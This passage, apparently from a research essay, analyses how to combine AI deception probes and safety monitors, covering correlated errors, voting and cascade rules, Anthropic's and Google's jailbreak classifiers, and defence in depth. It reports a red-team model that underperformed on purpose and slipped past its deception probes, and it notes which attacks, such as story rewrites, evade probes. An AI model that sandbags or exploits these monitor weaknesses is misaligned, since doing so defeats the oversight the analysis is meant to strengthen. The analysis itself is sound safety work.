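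The two probes used only the last token, so typos near it might explain part of their decline, but not why the model's own answers also got worse. A team with entirely new training data would probably have had the same problem. However, these were tests of factual truth, and the study reports AUROC separately for each method, which doesn't show whether the methods failed on the same statements.

Training the monitored model can also affect several probes at once. Oak, the second underperforming model in the Institute's audit, did badly only on computer-security puzzles, often because it formatted its commands wrongly. Its deception probes gave no higher scores when it was underperforming than when it had the password. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained another set of probes on maths solutions from a smaller model, which had been instructed to do badly on half of them. These probes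 used a different source of text and a different label from the deception probes. They partly worked on Cedar but also failed on Oak.

The probes may have failed because of Oak itself. The unusual habits the red team trained into it may have disrupted the activations the probes needed. Or Oak may have learned its mistakes as a reflex, with no internal representation of underperforming on purpose, in which case new training data would not help any deception probe. The same researchers also fitted both sets of probes with the same settings, which may be another shared cause of failure. The blue team noticed that the deception probe's scores didn't rise when it told Oak to underperform, so it disregarded those scores.

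Errors measured on ordinary data may coincide more often when someone chooses inputs to mislead the probes.

### A checklist for two probes

If nobody has counted how often two probes miss the same lies, a reviewer can still ask what their builders had in common. Each "yes" below is a reason to expect more shared misses. Answering "no" to every question would not show that the probes fail independently, because some lies may be hard for almost any probe to detect.

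- Did both builders use the same instructions, or close variants of them? For probes of Apollo's type, this is the first thing to check.
- Did their statements or transcripts come from the same collection? Two random samples from one collection still count as a "yes".
- Does the label have the same ambiguity in both training sets? If being told to lie and lying always go together in both, the two probes could learn the same wrong target.
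- Did the same language model, or closely related ones, write or label the examples? If so, it matters whether people checked the difficult cases.
- Do both probes use the same tokens from the same model? A typo or a round of further training could then affect both.
- Did both builders set their thresholds on the same ordinary conversations?
- Did one team reuse the other's code, or do the teams have members in common? Anyone who reused Apollo's released code, for example, could have inherited its apparent slip in setting the threshold.
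- Did both teams choose their final design using the same test set? If so, both may have kept the weaknesses that the test doesn't reveal, a problem Knight and Leveson avoided by giving each program its own acceptance test.

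## When a second probe adds safety

A second probe can catch deceptive responses that the first one misses, or it can avoid the first one's false alarms, which lets the operator lower both thresholds without flagging more honest responses. The rule for combining the probes' scores into one decision determines which benefit the operator gets. A fair test of a second probe keeps the total number of false alarms fixed, because a single probe will also catch more deception if its operator accepts more false alarms.

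### Rules for combining detectors

Operators have five common options:

- Flag if any probe fires. This is the rule from the earlier examples. It needs separate misses, and false alarms add up unless they coincide.
- Flag only if all probes fire. An honest response causes a false alarm only if every probe flags it, so this rule needs separate false alarms. A miss by one probe is enough to let deception through.
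- Take a majority vote. This tolerates one probe's unusual mistakes of either kind, but not a mistake that most of the probes share.
- Average the scores. Separate errors of either kind help, but probes with no information about a case dilute the score of one that has some.
- Run a cascade, in which a cheap probe scores everything and passes doubtful cases to a costlier classifier. This needs a classifier that can clear the probe's false alarms. If the classifier checks only what the probe passes on, it can't recover anything the probe failed to pass on.

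*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared the "any" and "all" rules on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One monitor used sparse-autoencoder features that respond when a particular name is the right continuation. The other used a hand-written rule to find the name that appears only once. Both caught every case. The feature monitor's false-alarm rate was about 1% on familiar sentences and 3 to 4% on unfamiliar ones, while the hand-written rule had no false alarms. Requiring both monitors to fire therefore removed every false alarm, and flagging when either fired did no better than the feature monitor alone.

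That result was nearly guaranteed, because neither monitor missed anything and so the "any" rule could not catch more. The hand-written rule alone did as well as the combination.

Munigety then assigned a cost of $50 to each miss and $0.42 to each false alarm, and assumed that 2% of queries contained an error to catch. The hand-written rule now failed 5% of the time, as it might on messier text. The feature monitor alone was cheapest, at $8.96 per thousand queries, compared with $1,000 for no monitor. The "all" rule caught at most 94% of errors, and the "any" rule added false alarms that cost more than the misses it prevented. When 20% of queries contained errors, the "any" rule was cheapest.

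The reason is a simple inequality. If a share π of responses is deceptive, adding a probe under the "any" rule pays only when

extra deception caught/extra honest responses flagged > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

where each quantity on the left is a share of its own class. With Munigety's prices and π at 2%, the right-hand side is about 0.41, so one more percentage point of false alarms has to buy at least 0.41 points of extra detection. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, it has to buy 84 points. A missed deception could cost far more than $50, of course, and then the second probe is easier to justify.

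### Three probes on a 1% budget

Suppose an operator will accept flagging at most 1% of honest responses, and a probe set to that limit misses 10% of deceptive ones. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average and 1.28 below the deceptive average, so the two averages are 3.61 standard deviations apart.

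The operator adds two more probes of the same quality and flags a response if any of the three fires. If their false alarms don't overlap, each probe can have only a third of the false-alarm budget. That raises each threshold to 2.71, only 0.90 below the deceptive average, so each probe misses 18.5% of deceptive responses. If the misses are independent, all three probes miss 0.185³, or about 0.6%. If the misses coincide but the false alarms don't, 18.5% of deceptive responses get through, and the operator would have done better with one probe.

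The same calculation works for the other rules. In the table below, "coincide" means the three probes give identical scores to every response in that class. Each entry is the share of deception missed when total false alarms are set at 1%.

| Rule | All errors independent | Misses coincide, false alarms independent | Misses independent, false alarms coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
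| Any fires | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| All fire | 0.7% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average score | 0.004% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The "all" rule does very well in the middle column, where the probes miss exactly the same responses. Because their false alarms are independent, each probe can flag 21.5% of honest responses and all three will flag only 1% together. That allows a low threshold, at which each probe misses very little. So a second probe can reduce misses even when both miss the same responses, as long as their false alarms don't fully overlap.

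Averaging looks safest here only because all three probes have some ability to detect every lie. The result changes when one probe detects a lie as well as before but the other two score it like an honest response. If false alarms are independent, the "any" rule misses 18% of such lies, averaging misses 60%, the majority vote 89% and the "all" rule 95%. Specialised probes like those Natarajan and colleagues proposed should therefore each be able to raise an alarm alone. Averaging suits probes that detect the same lies but have different noise.

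With the budget split evenly between two probes, each misses 15.1%. At these stricter thresholds, the pair beats the single probe only if the second probe misses less than about two-thirds of what the first misses. In the earlier example with easy and hard responses, the second probe missed 68% of what the first missed, which is roughly at that limit.

But nothing forces the operator to split the budget evenly. Giving the first probe nine-tenths of it and the second one-tenth changes the odds considerably:

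| Split of the 1% budget | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| First probe only | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9% and 0.1% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 2.3% | 15.1% |

The uneven split gets most of the possible benefit and risks less than one percentage point. But it requires a threshold at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores, which is hard to estimate because only about ten in 10,000 ordinary conversations score above it.

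### Gains that come from a larger budget

Published comparisons often allow the combined system to raise more alarms than its individual parts. *ReAP* (2026) tested two monitors for robots, one that recognises a failure under way and one that predicts failure from the robot's planned action. On 150 runs of a robot-control model called OpenVLA, flagging a run when either monitor fired caught 21 more failures than requiring both to fire, but it also produced 15 more false alarms. On a second model, π₀, it caught 13 more failures and produced two more false alarms.

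An operator deciding whether to add a second monitor needs to compare the pair with the better monitor alone. In the published counts for OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms. Adding the other monitor caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms. On π₀, adding the predictor to the other monitor caught four more failures with one more false alarm. Both monitors missed 13 of the OpenVLA failures, whereas about seven would be expected if their misses were independent. These counts come from one training seed.

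*B-CARE* (2026), a study of how to find a text classifier's mistakes, ranked cases by two methods and checked the top 20% of each list. The methods found partly different mistakes, but a reviewer who works through both lists may have to read up to 40% of the cases. Averaging the two scores keeps the reviewer's workload fixed, but it did not consistently improve the ranking.

A single badly calibrated probe can also use up the whole false-positive budget. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined detectors of AI-generated images. Taking the highest score gave an accuracy of 71.9%, about 23 points below a combination with learned weights, because one detector produced 396 false positives and all of them carried over to the combined result. The highest score still ranked images well, with an AUROC of 0.963, so resetting the threshold could have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

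### The effective number of detectors

The earlier formula for the effective number of detectors comes from the variance of an average. If *n* scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent scores would give σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the number of independent scores gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

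Three probes with ρ = 1/3 count as 3/(1 + 2/3) = 1.8 independent ones. In the worked example, averaging them widens the gap between the classes by √1.8, from 3.61 to 4.84 standard deviations, and misses fall from 10% to about 0.6%. With ρ = 0.8, three probes count as 1.15 and misses fall only to 6%. Each added probe helps less than the last because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand probes with ρ = 1/3 are worth no more than three independent ones.

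The calculation assumes that the probes are equally good, that their scores have equal variance, and that ρ is the same for honest and deceptive responses. It also describes only averages and does not show whether the detectors are any good.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that the effective number is a poor predictor of accuracy. On 400 pairs of responses, ten small open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.75, but their majority picked the better response only 60% of the time, partly because ties counted as wrong. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an effective number of 1.41, and their majority was right 93% of the time. Those three judges averaged 92% individually, so the majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than a typical judge. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

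Using leading models from different companies as judges didn't make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's own. It was only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the vote of the six leading judges but slightly less often than that of the best three.

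Treating agreement as independent confirmation can overstate the evidence. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. In one set of comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

The same mistake could mislead someone who reviews alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and each probe catches 90% of deception with 1% false alarms. A flag from one probe raises the probability of deception to about 0.9%. Flags from three probes raise it to 98.6% if the probes' errors are independent, but leave it at 0.9% if the probes are copies of one another. If they are copies, a reviewer who assumes independence would be almost certain that a flagged response is deceptive when it is probably honest.

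### A vote that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

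The paper attributes the vote's failure to correlated errors. They surely contributed, but so did the mix of models. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the weakest two scored below 60%, yet every model's vote counted equally. The vote still scored nearly ten points higher than a typical member. This is consistent with the earlier vote among programs, which corrected unusual mistakes but not common ones. An operator who already knows which detector is best should compare any combination with that detector, not with the average.

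At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but reaching that accuracy would require knowing which model to believe on each question. A set of detectors under the "any" rule can't reach it that way, because the rule raises an alarm whenever any detector does. It therefore collects every detector's false alarms as well as its correct detections.

### Cascades at Anthropic and Google

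The best results for combined detectors come from systems that pair a probe with a language model. Anthropic's cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues built to stop jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, runs a linear probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

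In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, but the probe could flag about a hundred times as much, sending about 5.5% to the classifier. In the worked example, a probe that misses 10% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-alarm rate would miss only 2.2% at a 5.5% rate. The full system would still miss at least that 2.2%, since the classifier never receives those exchanges.

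| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

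The saving in computation is large and easy to explain, but the evidence that the probe made the system safer is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two-classifier cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average, and they would have found one or none almost half the time by chance. The probe also didn't reduce refusals. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for its first published system, but the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system, as the table above shows. Better evidence that the probe contributes something different is the lower correlation between its scores and those of the external classifiers, and the gain from averaging on a fixed set of attacks.

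Google's cascade detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and call Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the scores in between, about 8% of cases. The combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

The miss rates of the two components suggest why they combine well:

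| Kind of attack | Probe misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash misses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Hidden in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Each detector caught some attacks that the other missed. At least 6.3% of the existing jailbreaks got past Flash but not the probe, and at least 21.8% of the story attacks got past the probe but not Flash. Whether the cascade benefits depends on the probe's scores, because a story attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches Flash. Google used these findings when it deployed probes for Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

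### Testing the case for defence in depth

AI developers often justify using several imperfect safeguards by appealing to defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review written for governments, explains that "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed." In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

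Written out for probes, the argument is:

1. No single probe is reliable enough.
2. Deception causes harm only if every probe misses it.
3. The probes miss things independently.
4. Adding a probe does not make the others worse.
5. Therefore the miss rates multiply, and a few ordinary probes give very strong protection.

Few dispute that single probes are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that monitors of a model's internal computation "lack robustness and reliability", and it judges most of the other safeguards it reviews similarly.

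The premise that harm requires every probe to miss leaves out what happens after a flag. If all the probes send their alarms to one reviewer who wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones, about 5% of the deception gets through even if the probes together catch everything. More probes might make this worse by giving the reviewer more false alarms to read. The 2026 report also notes that people who oversee automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine. A reviewer might trust three probes that raise no alarm more readily than one.

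Dung and Mai challenge the assumption of independence. They took seven techniques for training AI systems to be safe and judged which were vulnerable to each of seven conditions under which they might fail. The three cheapest techniques, including training on human feedback, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven were vulnerable to a model that generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. Representation engineering, the family of methods from which Apollo's probe takes its training recipe, had two weaknesses: dangerous generalisation and models that learn to deceive early in training.

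These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Some are inconsistent within the paper. The table treats iterated amplification, a method in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, as safe from early deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Techniques that share a weakness may also fail on different cases, just as programs with the same fault often failed on different inputs. Still, the table suggests a risk in stacking two deception probes. They belong in the same row, and a model that learned to disguise its activations would be a problem for both, whoever built them.

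The argument holds without full independence. A second probe that catches only a third of what the first one misses still reduces misses by a third, and the 2025 update claims no more than that. At fixed thresholds, adding a probe under the "any" rule cannot increase misses.

But a new probe usually weakens the others, because thresholds rarely stay fixed. An operator with a limited number of reviewers has to raise the first probe's threshold to make room for the second one's false alarms. With the 1% budget in the worked example, adding a probe can nearly double the number of cases the others miss. Dung and Mai's calculation leaves out false alarms, as does the picture of stacked Swiss cheese slices that the 2025 update uses to illustrate defence in depth, where an extra slice is at worst useless.

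The remaining case is for combining different kinds of safeguards. The 2026 report gives the example of a model trained to be safe, combined with input and output filters and a monitor. It recommends this only cautiously, as something that "may be needed", and notes that there is little evidence about how well safeguards work in real use.

### Another probe, a better probe or a different source

Money for a second probe could instead go toward improving the first. In the worked example, two independent probes that split the budget evenly miss 2.3%. A single probe would match that if the gap between its class averages were about 20% wider. Two probes that share most of their misses would help much less, so the choice depends on how hard the first probe is to improve and how different the second can be.

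Kramár and colleagues' results favour improving the design, at least when the weakness has an obvious cause. Changing how their attention probe combines tokens fixed most of its trouble with very long prompts, without any long training data. Training the original design on long prompts did slightly better, missing 1.3% of the hidden attacks instead of 3.0%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither change helped much with attacks rewritten as stories, which the three versions missed between 35% and 43% of the time. Flash missed about half as many of those, so a different kind of detector was the better choice for that weakness.

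Adding copies of the same design seems to be the worst option. *Fusion Under Component Failure* began with five image detectors, three of which were versions of one architecture. Removing two of those three left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, and the paper describes the system as three detectors rather than five.

Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failures to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. For a pair of detectors A and B with miss rates *a* and *b*, the trade is easy to calculate, because

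P(both miss) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the earlier example, both probes miss the same 4% of cases, and φ is 0.33. Suppose further training reduces B's misses from 10% to 8% but also makes B more like A, raising φ to 0.5. The share of cases that both probes miss then rises to 4.9%, so B is a worse backup even though it is a better probe on its own.

*SpecLook* (2026) found this with two models that answer questions about images. When the second model saw the same view of the image as the first, its error rate fell from 18.7% to 15.5%. But the correlation between the two models' errors rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions that both got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points. Choosing the second model by its own accuracy would therefore have meant picking the version that was more often wrong on the same questions as the first.

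A probe that misses 70% of what it should catch is a poor backup, even if its misses are independent of the first probe's. If the two share a false-alarm budget, its false alarms also leave fewer for the better probe. To check whether a particular pair helps, an operator can set thresholds on one set of labelled conversations, then compare the pair with the best single probe on another set, at the same total number of false alarms. The comparison should include an uneven split of the budget, because a second probe that doesn't help with half of it may still help with a tenth.
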